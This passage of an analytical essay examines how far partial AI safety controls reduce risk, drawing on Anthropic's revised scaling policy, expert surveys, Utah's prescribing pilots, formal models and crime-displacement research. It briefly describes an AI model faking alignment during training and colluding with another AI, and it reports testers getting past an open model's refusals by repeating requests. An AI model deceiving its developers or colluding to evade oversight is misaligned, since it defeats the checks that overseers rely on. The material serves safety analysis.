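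Paul Christiano, then head of the Alignment Research Center, agreed with the critics that RSPs were not enough. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he said an effective global pause would reduce risk more than RSPs would. He supported RSPs because he expected them to make good regulation more likely and to give outsiders a text they could criticise. He wrote that he would have had serious reservations if he had expected them to make regulation harder.

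So the two sides disagreed less about the quality of the first RSP than about what would happen next. The defenders' argument depended on regulation following, or at least on companies keeping their promises until it did.

### February 2026: the promise to pause goes

Some regulation followed, though it mostly requires companies to publish their plans. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) with a version that no longer commits the company to pause on its own.

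Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in the accompanying post. First, it could no longer tell clearly from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't establish that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were out before the results. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company alone, since the research organisation RAND had judged the highest of its security levels for model weights "currently not possible".

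The policy also makes an argument about competition. It says the public cares about the total risk from all developers, and if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development and the careful one loses its influence. This is a serious argument, but any developer could make it at any time, including those who want an excuse, and the policy acknowledges that the situation "has not yet arisen".

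Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still makes a few promises to delay, but they depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. Neither promise applies in a close race where some competitors lack strong safety measures, which is the scenario people fear most.

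In exchange, Anthropic promises more disclosure. Every three to six months it will publish a Risk Report that covers the remaining absolute risk and any gap between its own measures and its recommendations for the industry. The company must acknowledge a high absolute risk even if its own marginal contribution is small, which partly answers the "boiling frog" objection to marginal risk. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy still decide whether the case for going ahead is adequate. Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report.

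Zvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered every laboratory's safety promises worthless. The criticism became much more public on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, when the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public, and calls it "not a safe AI company". According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), CAIS's charges included the dropped pause commitments. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. The signatories included Nobel laureates and people who want AI built as fast as possible.

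The critics' best point is that a promise to pause is useful only if it holds when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before it was tested. People may have joined the company, invested in it or argued for lighter regulation because they believed the promise. Anthropic's share sale raised more than $81 billion, so a reputation for safety is worth money, and the company has a reason to keep that reputation even after its practices change. There had been an earlier sign that Anthropic might weaken its commitments. Its policy change log records that on 14 May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for its third safety level, which no longer required protection against certain insiders (Anthropic, 2026). It brought that level into force the same month.

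Anthropic's best reply is that the old policy worked where it was specific. To meet the third level, the company built classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers for weapons-related content, and it has kept them running since May 2025. The policy left the higher levels largely blank, so the promise to pause depended on safeguards nobody had defined. Leaving in place a promise that the company did not expect to be able to honour would also have given false assurance. The statement's use of "quietly" for the weakened pledges is unfair to the February change, which Anthropic announced on its website with its reasons.

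The critics are right that the new policy guarantees less protection than the old one. It could still give a more accurate assurance, because it requires the company to describe its own shortfall, but only to people who read the reports. Most customers and investors won't read them and will know only the company's brand.

Twelve days after the statement came out, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Although the company had dropped its promise to pause, it had clarified in April that it remained free to do so whenever it saw fit. But pausing general release is a smaller step than the pause in development that the 2023 policy had promised, and because the pause is voluntary, the company can end it when it chooses.

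In July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that other companies were also retreating. A joint promise would in principle answer the argument about competition. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*, six US companies signed a White House accord on safety practices on 29 September 2026, but its commitments are voluntary.

### Are the severe risks few and known?

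The best available test is a survey led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round the experts saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and could revise their own, a procedure called the Delphi method. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to democracy or rights on a civilisational scale.

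The experts gave 18 of the 24 risk categories at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if organisations and governments added no new AI-specific measures. Dangerous capabilities had the highest chance, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. The chance was 18.0% for concentration of power, 16.6% for competition between developers and 12.8% for false information. The five categories with the highest average severity scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5.

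This is much flatter than the pattern in Researcher, the hypothetical Singapore agent, where nine of 28 rows carried about three-quarters of the total score. A rough calculation gives the difference. The categories closest to the company frameworks are dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and misaligned AI, which had about 17%. Suppose every category without a figure here had the lowest value the results allow, which is 10% for twelve of them and 5% for the other six. The three framework categories would then supply 59.5 of about 257 percentage points, or 23%. With more realistic values for the rest, their share would be lower still. (The total is not the probability of anything, because the categories overlap and catastrophes may occur together.)

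Saeri and colleagues also asked experts what would happen if organisations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts. The estimated chance of catastrophe fell to 12% each for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks, and to 9% for misalignment. Five categories stayed above 10%, including environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation, which a chatbot classifier can do little about. The risks that developers already work on fell more, perhaps because they are easier to treat or only because they started higher. The study can't distinguish these explanations, and Saeri and colleagues didn't tell the experts which measures to imagine.

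There are good reasons not to take the percentages literally. The experts specialized in AI risk, and people who spend their careers on a danger tend to rate it highly. Some had nominated themselves, and each rated only the categories in which they claimed expertise. Participants in an earlier forecasting tournament put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, although the tournament's threshold was around 800 million deaths rather than one million. A loss of $100 billion is also a fairly low threshold for a technology on which companies spend several times that much each year. The 10% cutoff is arbitrary too, and the 95% confidence interval for false information, 8.9% to 18.1%, falls on both sides of it.

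These biases would affect the overall level of estimated risk more than how evenly it is spread across categories. If all the experts exaggerated by a factor of ten, severe risk would still be spread over many categories.

A stronger defence of the short lists is that the survey's scale stops at "catastrophic", so an event that killed a million people and one that killed a billion would get the same label. If engineered pandemics or uncontrolled AI are the main ways a billion people could be killed, they could account for most of the expected harm while looking only slightly worse than false information in the survey. That would justify putting them first, but not telling the public that the severe risks are under control once those two have safeguards.

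### Limiting the use to fit the controls

Rules that start with the most severe risks allow a general-purpose system into wide use and add controls for its worst uses. Utah has tried the opposite approach with AI that prescribes medicine, permitting one narrow use that people can check and leaving all other uses prohibited.

According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree to adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period, but the agency that regulates the profession must also sign the agreement. In October 2026, such a pilot began for an AI from Nolla Health that issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review described the terms in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.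 A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

The list probably does more for safety than the doctors do. Isotretinoin, a drug for severe acne, can cause serious birth defects. Patients swallow it, so it can't be on a list of topical treatments, and the AI can't prescribe it however badly it reasons. The list gives less protection against a wrong diagnosis, such as mistaking a rash for acne when it is a sign of something worse.

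A clean record over 100 patients is compatible with a serious error rate as high as 3%, and a clean record over 500 patients with a rate as high as 0.6%. These limits come from the chance of seeing no serious errors in *n* independent cases, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ if the true error rate is *p*. Setting that chance to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Such rates may well be acceptable for acne creams, but even 0.6% would be alarming for a drug with a narrow margin between a helpful and a harmful dose.

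Utah's earlier pilot, with the company Doctronic, is riskier because its AI renews nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and after that reviewers sample about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Even if physicians find no errors in the first 250, the error rate in that class could still be 1.2%. In the later stage, if ten of 10,000 renewals were seriously wrong, a random 10% sample would miss all ten about a third of the time.

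In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot, as the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) acknowledges. Permitting only a narrow use still requires a judgement about risk, and people can draw the boundary in the wrong place.

This design can also mislead people as the controls loosen. The statement "A physician approves every prescription" is true for Nolla's 80th patient but no longer true for the 180th, who may have read it in the same news story. The design works best if the company tells each patient which stage they are in.

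Utah can draw its boundary because the acne system's purpose was set in advance. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot list everything its customers will use it for. It can hold back a release or limit access to vetted users, but it gives up both options if it publishes the model's weights for anyone to download. Mistral, a French company that does this, told Axios that its customers can build in the safety controls their own setting requires. Some will, and a hospital that adapts such a model could copy Utah's short list, but Mistral cannot make the others add controls.

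## When a subset of controls lowers risk: formal models

Rules that start with a few severe risks can remove most of the expected harm or very little of it, depending on how those risks relate to the rest. Small calculations with invented numbers show when each result holds and which assumption a claim about partial protection relies on. Several such claims reverse when the assumption changes. The calculations can't be used to estimate how much harm a company's own controls prevent.

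### Separate risks

Suppose a company expects five risks from its AI systems to cost it $50,000, $25,000, $15,000, $7,000 and $3,000 a year, or $100,000 in all. It can afford controls for the two largest, and each control removes 90% of the loss it addresses. These two controls cut the expected annual loss by $67,500, to $32,500. Controls on all five risks would cut it by $90,000, so the first two provide three-quarters of that protection. If the company had instead controlled the two smallest risks because they were easiest to fix, it would still expect to lose $91,000 a year.

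This is the best case for a severity-first rollout, and it depends on a few risks being much larger than the others. With five equal losses of 20, any two controls would leave 64 of the original 100. If we treat the percentage points in the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues as losses, controls that removed 90% of the losses in the three categories closest to company frameworks would cut the total by at most about 21%.

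The risks also have to be separate, so that a control on one leaves the other four unchanged. That is reasonable for accidents, since fixing a company's hiring software won't make its chatbot give wrong refund advice more often. But people who want to cause harm can look for whatever the company has left unprotected.

### Several ways in

Suppose an attacker wants a customer database and can reach it through a chat app, a programming interface, a browser extension or a contractor's account. Each entrance is open with probability 0.5, independently of the others, and the attacker tries all four. All four are closed with probability 0.5⁴, or about 6%, so the attacker succeeds about 94% of the time. Adding a control to an entrance lowers its probability of being open from 0.5 to 0.05.

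| Controls in place | Expected loss from the five separate risks | Attacker's chance of success with four entrances |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 94% |
| 1 | 55 | 88% |
| 2 | 32.5 | 77% |
| 3 | 19 | 57% |
| 4 | 12.7 | 19% |
| 5 | 10 | (only four entrances) |

Each added control lowers risk by more than the one before when an attacker can choose among alternative entrances, and by less when the risks are separate. With alternative entrances, every control multiplies the chance that all of them hold by 1.9 (0.95 divided by 0.5). That chance starts small, so the later multiplications add more to it. The fourth control takes 39 percentage points off the attacker's chance of success, while the first three together take off 37. A company that reports having "three out of four" controls therefore has slightly less than half the protection that all four would give.

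This result depends on how persistent the attacker is. An attacker with time to try only one entrance, chosen at random, would start with a 50% chance of getting in, and each control would lower that by 11 percentage points. If an unprotected entrance is always open, three controls do nothing to stop an attacker who can try all four entrances, until the fourth control is in place. A program can try four entrances almost as easily as one, so for most online systems it is safer to assume a persistent attacker.

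Economists call the extreme version a weakest-link problem. Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses the example of a city wall. Its strength may depend on the builders' combined effort or on its lowest point, or there may be several walls, of which only the highest matters. Each builder weighs the benefit of a safe city against the cost of the work. When only the lowest point matters, nobody gains by building higher than the least willing builder, who therefore sets the level for everyone. It can even happen that nobody builds, because one builder's effort is wasted if the others do nothing. If builders' costs differ, adding more builders makes a weakest-link system less reliable but a combined-effort system more reliable.

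Varian also shows that making people pay for the failures they cause is generally not enough in a weakest-link system. A standard of care that everyone has to meet works better, partly because each person then knows what to expect of the others. This supports the Australian advice to advance all of the Essential Eight together.

But many systems have more than one line of defence. The essay *The Weakest Link Fallacy* argues that engineers never build properly designed secure systems as a chain, and compares them to planes that can lose an engine and keep flying. Suppose the customer database has its own access limit that stops nine in ten intruders, whichever entrance they used. Even with no controls on the entrances, the attacker's chance of success falls from 94% to about 9%, compared with 19% when all four entrances are secured. A company that can afford only one control should therefore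 look for a point that every route passes through.

### An attacker who chooses the target

Attackers may also have several targets to choose from. Suppose the same five figures are the damage an attacker could do at five different sites, and the attacker strikes where the damage would be greatest. Without controls, the company loses 50. Controls that are 90% effective at the two largest sites reduce the possible damage there to 5 and 2.5, so the attacker moves to the third site and does 15, which is still 70% less than the loss without controls.

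The company could do better with the same effort. If removing a point of damage takes the same effort at every site, the two controls use enough effort to remove 67.5 points. Spread over the three largest sites, that effort would bring each of them down to 7.5. An attacker who chose the site could then do at most 7.5 points of damage, half as much as under the original plan. If the site is picked at random, the expected loss is the same under both plans, because the damage figures for the five sites add up to 32.5 either way.

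Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, solved the general problem of dividing a limited budget between sites. The best policy against chance is to concentrate the money on priority sites where it has the most impact, while the best policy against a strategic attacker is to spread it to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites. The common practice of dividing the budget in proportion to risk is not optimal in either case. They assume that each extra dollar spent on a site does as much good as the last. Real controls often become more expensive as they approach perfection, which is another reason to prefer decent controls on several severe risks to a nearly perfect control on one.

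In practice, a defender may not know what the attacker wants. Bier (2007), in *Choosing What to Protect*, studied this case with an attacker who can see the defences. Strengthening one location makes an attack on the others more likely. The defender sometimes does best to leave a location undefended, or even prefers it to be more vulnerable, because an easy target of little value may draw attacks away from an important one. Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), in *Choosing What to Protect*, use the same set-up and add that the defender does better to allocate resources centrally. A department that secures only its own agent has no reason to consider the attacks it diverts to other departments.

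The best available defence can therefore include a gap, which a strict all-or-nothing rule would not allow. This applies only when the locations hold different things and the defender cares about the losses at all of them. It doesn't justify leaving open one of four entrances to the same database, or using other people's data as the easy target.

Partial controls can also make an attack not worth the effort. In Varian's model of a single attacker and defender, the result depends on the difference between their efforts. If the defender's costs are lower relative to what is at stake, the attacker gives up and the defender needs only enough effort to keep deterring the attack. If the attacker has the advantage, the defender has to make the greatest effort possible. A modest control might therefore be enough against someone mildly curious about building a weapon but nearly useless against a well-funded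 group.

### Layers that fail together

Defence in depth means using several controls against the same harm. If two filters each miss 10% of dangerous requests and fail independently, only 1% get through both. But their failures may not be independent, because a request worded strangely enough to confuse one filter may well confuse the other.

Reliability engineers call this common-cause failure, and they have been measuring it for decades. The usual tool is the beta factor, β, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with its backup. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, K. N. Fleming introduced it in 1975. If each of two controls misses with probability *q*, both miss with a probability of roughly

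((1 − β)*q*)² + β*q*

With *q* = 0.1 and β = 0.1, this is 0.0081 + 0.01, or about 1.8%. The filters share only a tenth of their failures, but those failures account for more than half of the requests that get through. A third filter of the same kind would lower the total to just under 1.1%, and adding more could not lower it below 1%. That floor is somewhat too high, because the formula assumes that a shared cause defeats every filter at once.

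The safety standard IEC 61508 gives a β of 0.01 to 0.1 for sensors and for final elements such as valves, so 0.1 is at the top of its range. Engineers choose a value with a checklist of 37 questions, and Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the questions are ambiguous and the scores seem arbitrary. Their list of shared features that can make components fail together is more useful for AI. It includes design, software, staff, procedures and environment. Two filters that one team built from the same language model and trained on the same examples would share nearly all of these, so a β of 0.1 may be too low for them.

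Even the nuclear industry finds shared failures hard to estimate. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, analysed records from US nuclear plants and found that the share of failures affecting several components differed greatly by component and cause. For one category of motor-driven pump failures, the share was about 1.1% overall but 3.5% when the cause was environmental. Shared failures fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about three a year in 2017–2020, which is good for safety but leaves less data for future estimates.

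There has been little work on this question for AI. Dung and Mai (2025) knew of no earlier dedicated treatment when they wrote *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. They consider an example with ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, the chance is one in ten, so using all ten is no safer than using one.

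Dung and Mai then compared seven techniques for making AI models safe with seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a model that pretends during training to share its developers' goals. The techniques closest to current practice shared most of their weaknesses. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers was vulnerable to five of the seven conditions. Training it on another AI's ratings and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model were both vulnerable to the same five, plus collusion between the two AIs. Having two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge shared only one weakness with a less similar technique, in which researchers find and alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as honesty.

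Their table records whether a technique could fail in some condition but not how often it would, and they call the analysis exploratory. It also covers training methods, whereas a company's other controls, such as access limits and human approvals, may have less in common. Still, they are right that adding a different layer can help more than adding a better one. A second filter that misses 15% of dangerous requests but fails independently of the first would let 1.5% through, less than the 1.8% let through with a filter that misses only 10% but is similar to the first.

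### How behaviour can undo the gain

Some people blocked by a control will find another route. If a rollout removes a share *r* of the original harm, and a share *s* of the attempts it blocks succeeds elsewhere, the net reduction is *r*(1 − *s*). The company with five separate risks has an *r* of 0.675. If 40% of what it blocks gets through another way, the reduction shrinks to 0.405, and 59.5% of the original harm remains. Displacement can cancel the gain, but it makes partial controls worse than none only if the displaced attempts do more damage than the original ones would have. That could happen if a monitored chatbot refuses someone who then turns to an unmonitored model.

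The controls can also make people feel safe enough to use a system more, or less carefully. Suppose exposure grows by a fraction *g* for this reason. The harm is then (1 − *r*)(1 + *g*) times what it was with no controls, so the rollout helps only while

(1 − *r*)(1 + *g*) < 1, which is the same as *g* < *r*/(1 − *r*).

With an *r* of 0.675, exposure has to reach 3.08 times its original level before the controls do net harm. This break-even point is much lower for weaker programmes. Controls that removed 21% of the harm, as in the rough calculation from the expert survey, would stop helping once exposure had grown by about a quarter. If the company with four entrances had secured only one, a 6% rise in attacks would cancel the benefit. The two effects also combine. With *s* at 40%, the break-even point for the company with five risks falls from 3.08 to 1.68 times the original exposure.

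The condition assumes that all the risks grow by the same factor. If only the three uncontrolled risks grew, they would have to reach 3.7 times their original size to cancel the gain. Growth that would have happened anyway doesn't count against the controls. The formula also leaves out benefits, and a company might reasonably accept somewhat more total harm if its agent did three times as much useful work.

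False assurance can increase *g*. In the earlier example, controls cut an agent's serious errors from ten a year to four, but its board believes it makes only one. The board could multiply the agent's workload by nine and expect nine errors a year, one fewer than before the controls, when the agent would actually make 36. Errors would return to ten a year at 2.5 times the original workload, a limit the board can't calculate from the figures it believes.

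### Controls that depend on one another

A control can do harm when another control it depends on is missing. Logging everything that users type helps a security team investigate problems, but if the company doesn't restrict access to the logs, it has created another store of personal data that thieves could steal. Unprotected logs may therefore be worse than no logs, even if logs with restricted access would be better.

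In economics, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published a general result of this kind in 1956, the theory of the second best. If one condition for an ideal outcome can't be met, meeting all the others is generally no longer the best choice, even when it is possible. This means that one can't judge a programme by counting how many features of the ideal one it has, but it doesn't show that partial rollouts usually do harm. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* argues that the theorem matters for choosing abstract principles as well as the policies to carry them out.

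The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests that if the value of an outcome comes from separate features that are good in themselves, and more of each is always better, then the best achievable outcome is plausibly the one closest to the ideal. The company with five separate risks fits this description, since reducing any of the losses is an improvement whatever happens to the other four. But controls are only a means of reducing losses, so more of a control, such as logging, is not always better.

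Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, found a similar problem in AI regulation. In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Safety is a single number. In the simplest version, the developer raises safety from zero to *x* at a cost of *x*², the specialist raises it further to *y* at a cost of (*y* − *x*)², and they share revenue of *y*. If they split the revenue equally and no rules apply, the developer raises safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5.

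Then a regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach at least 0.49. The developer can now invest nothing, because the specialist still makes a small profit by doing all the work. The developer's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.245, the specialist's falls from 0.19 to less than 0.005, and safety drops to 0.49. This loss is small, but lower floors can do more harm. With an equal split, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and a floor of 0.38 would reduce it by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues proved that, in this simple version, some weak floor on the specialist lowers safety however the two divide the revenue, unless one of them takes all of it.

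Stronger rules have the opposite effect. A floor above 0.5 can't backfire, since the developer and specialist would have reached 0.5 without regulation. If the regulator requires 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the specialist, safety doubles and each side's profit rises to 0.25. Both would have liked such a deal without regulation, but neither could trust the other to keep it.

In this model, a partial rule makes things worse even though everyone judges safety accurately. The developer cuts back on safety because it knows that someone else has to make up the difference. The result requires customers who pay more for safer products, a developer who moves first, and a specialist with enough profit to absorb the extra cost. A developer that also worries about its reputation would have less freedom to cut back. The EU's current order avoids the pattern that backfires, because its duties for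 general-purpose developers took effect first. In an example with three specialists, Laufer and colleagues found that a minimum safety level for the developer alone raised safety slightly in all three fields. But the EU's duties are mostly about process and don't set a minimum level of safety as the model does.

### A maturity model for employees' own AI accounts

*Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026) covers employees who use personal ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude accounts for work, outside the company's security systems. It describes five levels of maturity, from a ban alone at Level 1 to fully integrated controls at Level 5. It concludes that partial governance gives only partial protection and that a false sense of security is itself a risk. Both conclusions are plausible, but the model assumes that partial governance gives only partial protection, so it cannot support that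 conclusion.

The model counts seven families of technical control, such as tools that find sensitive data, stop it from leaving or block certain websites. Coverage is the number of active families divided by seven. The gap is the share of existing frameworks' coverage that a company can't enforce on accounts it doesn't own. Bello and Hastings assume that without technical controls only a quarter of what the frameworks nominally cover is enforceable, which produces a starting gap of about 0.77. At any later level,

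gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.9 × coverage)

Level 3 has three active families, so its coverage is 3/7, or 0.43, and its gap is 0.77 × (1 − 0.386), or about 0.47. Because the formula is linear, each additional family reduces the gap by about 0.1, whichever family it is and whichever ones the company already has. The formula therefore makes protection proportional to coverage.

The poor result for bans also follows from how the model is defined. A ban activates none of the seven families, so its coverage is zero, which the formula defines as the baseline. Bello and Hastings have other reasons to doubt bans, including evidence that employees hide what they are doing, but the model doesn't strengthen those reasons.

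The paper acknowledges most of this. It describes the model as "parameterized, not empirical" and the direction of its trends as "structurally guaranteed rather than tuned". It also tests whether the trends hold under different assumptions, varying the enforceable fraction from 0.15 to 0.40 and changing the weights in a separate overall score. The gap shrank at every level in each test, but this was almost inevitable because none of the variations changed the straight line.

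Level 3 looks very different under another assumption about how the controls combine. Suppose each family guards one of seven routes by which data can leave the company. As with the four entrances, each route is open with probability 0.5, or 0.05 once it has a control, and a determined employee tries them all. The data gets out 99% of the time with no controls, 95% with three of the seven, and 30% with all seven. But an employee who only wants to finish a report may give up at the first blocked website, in which case three controls could protect nearly as well as seven.

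The score also leaves out harms that no data control can detect. An employee at a Level 5 company could still ask a personal chatbot for legal precedents and file the ones it invented. Bello and Hastings assign that risk to human checking, which they don't quantify because they have no sound basis for the weights.

As a next step, they propose a laboratory with a simulated document store, scripted employees and a detection system, to measure how much data actually escapes. Researchers could switch the controls on one at a time, in different orders, to find out whether protection grows in proportion to coverage, comes mostly from the first few controls, or depends on the last one.

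## How attackers and users respond to partial protection

A partial rollout can lose some of its protection to displacement and to risk compensation, in which people take more risk because they feel safe. Most measurements of these losses come from outside AI, from research on terrorism, street crime, online privacy, floods and road safety. They suggest that both losses occur but are usually smaller than the protection gained, with some important exceptions.

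### Metal detectors and kidnappings

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, tracked transnational terrorist attacks by quarter from 1968 to 1988. They modeled each type of attack as depending on past numbers of attacks of every type, so the model could detect a rise in kidnappings after a fall in hijackings. They then tested whether the pattern shifted when governments introduced each of six policies.

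Metal detectors in airports reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats. But according to *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, assassinations rose, as did other kinds of hostage-taking, including kidnappings and barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and the people inside it.

Whether total harm fell depends on how one weighs these attacks. A hijacking can endanger a hundred people or more and a kidnapping often only one, but most hostages survive, unlike assassination victims. According to the US National Science Foundation's account of his research, Sandler concluded that attackers who bypassed facilities and targeted people may have caused fewer incidents but greater human harm. A government that counted only incidents would have believed that things were improving.

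The study compares the world before and after each policy, so anything else that changed at about the same time could distort the results. The United States began screening all airline passengers in January 1973, and a month later Cuba agreed to return or prosecute hijackers. That agreement may explain some of the fall in hijackings. It is a less plausible explanation for the rise in kidnappings, although terrorism was changing for many other reasons in the 1970s.

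### Street crime moves less than people expect

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes crime harder by changing a place or object, for example with better locks or lighting. The evaluations contained 574 observations of whether crime had moved to other places, times, targets or methods. Such displacement appeared in 26% of them. In 27%, crime also fell where nobody had added protection, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. This could happen, for instance, because burglars know that some houses on a street have new alarms but not which ones.

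When displacement did occur, it was on average smaller than the gain. The 26% is the share of observations in which some crime seemed to move, not the share of crimes that moved. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether each observation was "consistent with" displacement. The centre recommends using the figures only as a general guide.

Later reviews of policing reached similar conclusions. *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) concluded that displacement is "far from inevitable" and that diffusion of benefits is likelier. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 studies of police who concentrated on the few places that generate half of all crime. This is about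 the closest criminology comes to a severity-first rollout. Crime or disorder fell noticeably in 62 of 78 tests. The average effect was small, and smaller in the randomised experiments, but nearby areas were more likely to benefit than to suffer. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, which covers 43 studies of larger areas, also finds that displacement is uncommon.

Two analyses of a very large experiment in Bogotá, Colombia, disagree about which crimes moved to nearby streets, or whether any did. In 2016 the city randomly assigned 1,919 high-crime streets to extra police patrols, better municipal services, both or neither. According to the summary in *Low-rank bilinear autoregressive models for three-way criminal activity tensors* (2025), an early analysis found that increases in crime within 250 metres outweighed any reduction on the treated streets, and concluded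 that the police had pushed property crime "around the corner". *Unconditional Randomization Tests for Interference* (2024) applied a different test to the policing data and found displacement of violent crime but not of property crime. The result for violent crime was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

Displacement can make it misleading to compare a protected district with its neighbour. Suppose each district would have had 100 burglaries without protection. One is protected and falls to 80, but ten of the burglaries it avoids move next door, so the neighbour rises to 110. The difference between the districts is 30, although protection prevented only ten burglaries overall. If the benefits had instead spread and the neighbour had fallen to 90, the difference would be only ten, although protection would have prevented 30 burglaries.

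Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini (2026), in *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals*, propose forecasting what would have happened in each place from its own past, instead of comparing it with its neighbours. This can estimate the total effect even if nobody knows where the crime went. But it assumes that the past would have remained a good guide, which is hard to defend over long periods. For AI, the assumption would be hard to defend even over quite short periods, because a new model can change what attackers can do within a month.

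### Persistence and substitutes

The terrorism and street crime results differ for two main reasons: how determined the attacker is, and how easy it is to find a substitute. The share of blocked attempts that succeed elsewhere is roughly the chance that the person tries again multiplied by the chance that the other route works. If 30% of would-be burglars try another house and half of those succeed, 15% of the blocked burglaries come back. If 90% of a terrorist group's blocked attacks lead to another attempt and 80% of those succeed, 72% come back. (These figures are invented.)

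Much street crime depends on a convenient opportunity. Braga and colleagues give the example of a drug market on a poorly lit corner beside an abandoned building, close to a busy road. The dealers need hiding places and passing customers, and the next corner may have neither. A group that wants hostages to bargain with has more choices, since it can take them from a plane, an embassy or the street. Drug dealers can be persistent too, because they have a business to run. *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025), a study of police crackdowns in Fortaleza, Brazil, mentions four studies of crackdowns on drug trafficking that found displacement.

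The researchers also looked in different places. Many of the policing studies measured crime in the streets just outside the protected area, so they would miss a burglar who took up online fraud. Enders and Sandler looked for changes of method anywhere in the world.

### Open models and borrowed accounts

When an AI company blocks a harmful use, users may have a very close substitute. They can download an open-weight model, such as one of Mistral's, or buy access to a closed model through someone else's account.

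In November 2026, Britain's NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). In the agency's account, the attackers run hacking frameworks, software that lets AI agents search for weaknesses and exploit them, together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to an API, or programming interface, without the right to do so.

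NCSC's account describes what attackers use but doesn't show that restrictions on other models made them use it. Open models are also cheaper. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, an attacker might well switch even if the closed models never refused anything. In an assessment published before Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, NCSC already expected most threat groups to use or adapt commercial and open-source models.

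In AISI's tests, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model from seven months earlier. The open models' safeguards barely slowed the testers down. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks, they asked again until it complied.

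A restriction on the best closed model may therefore give defenders four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The delay still helps if they use it to fix their software. It could be longer for the newest models, since AISI says its results don't predict whether open models will match the jumps in ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

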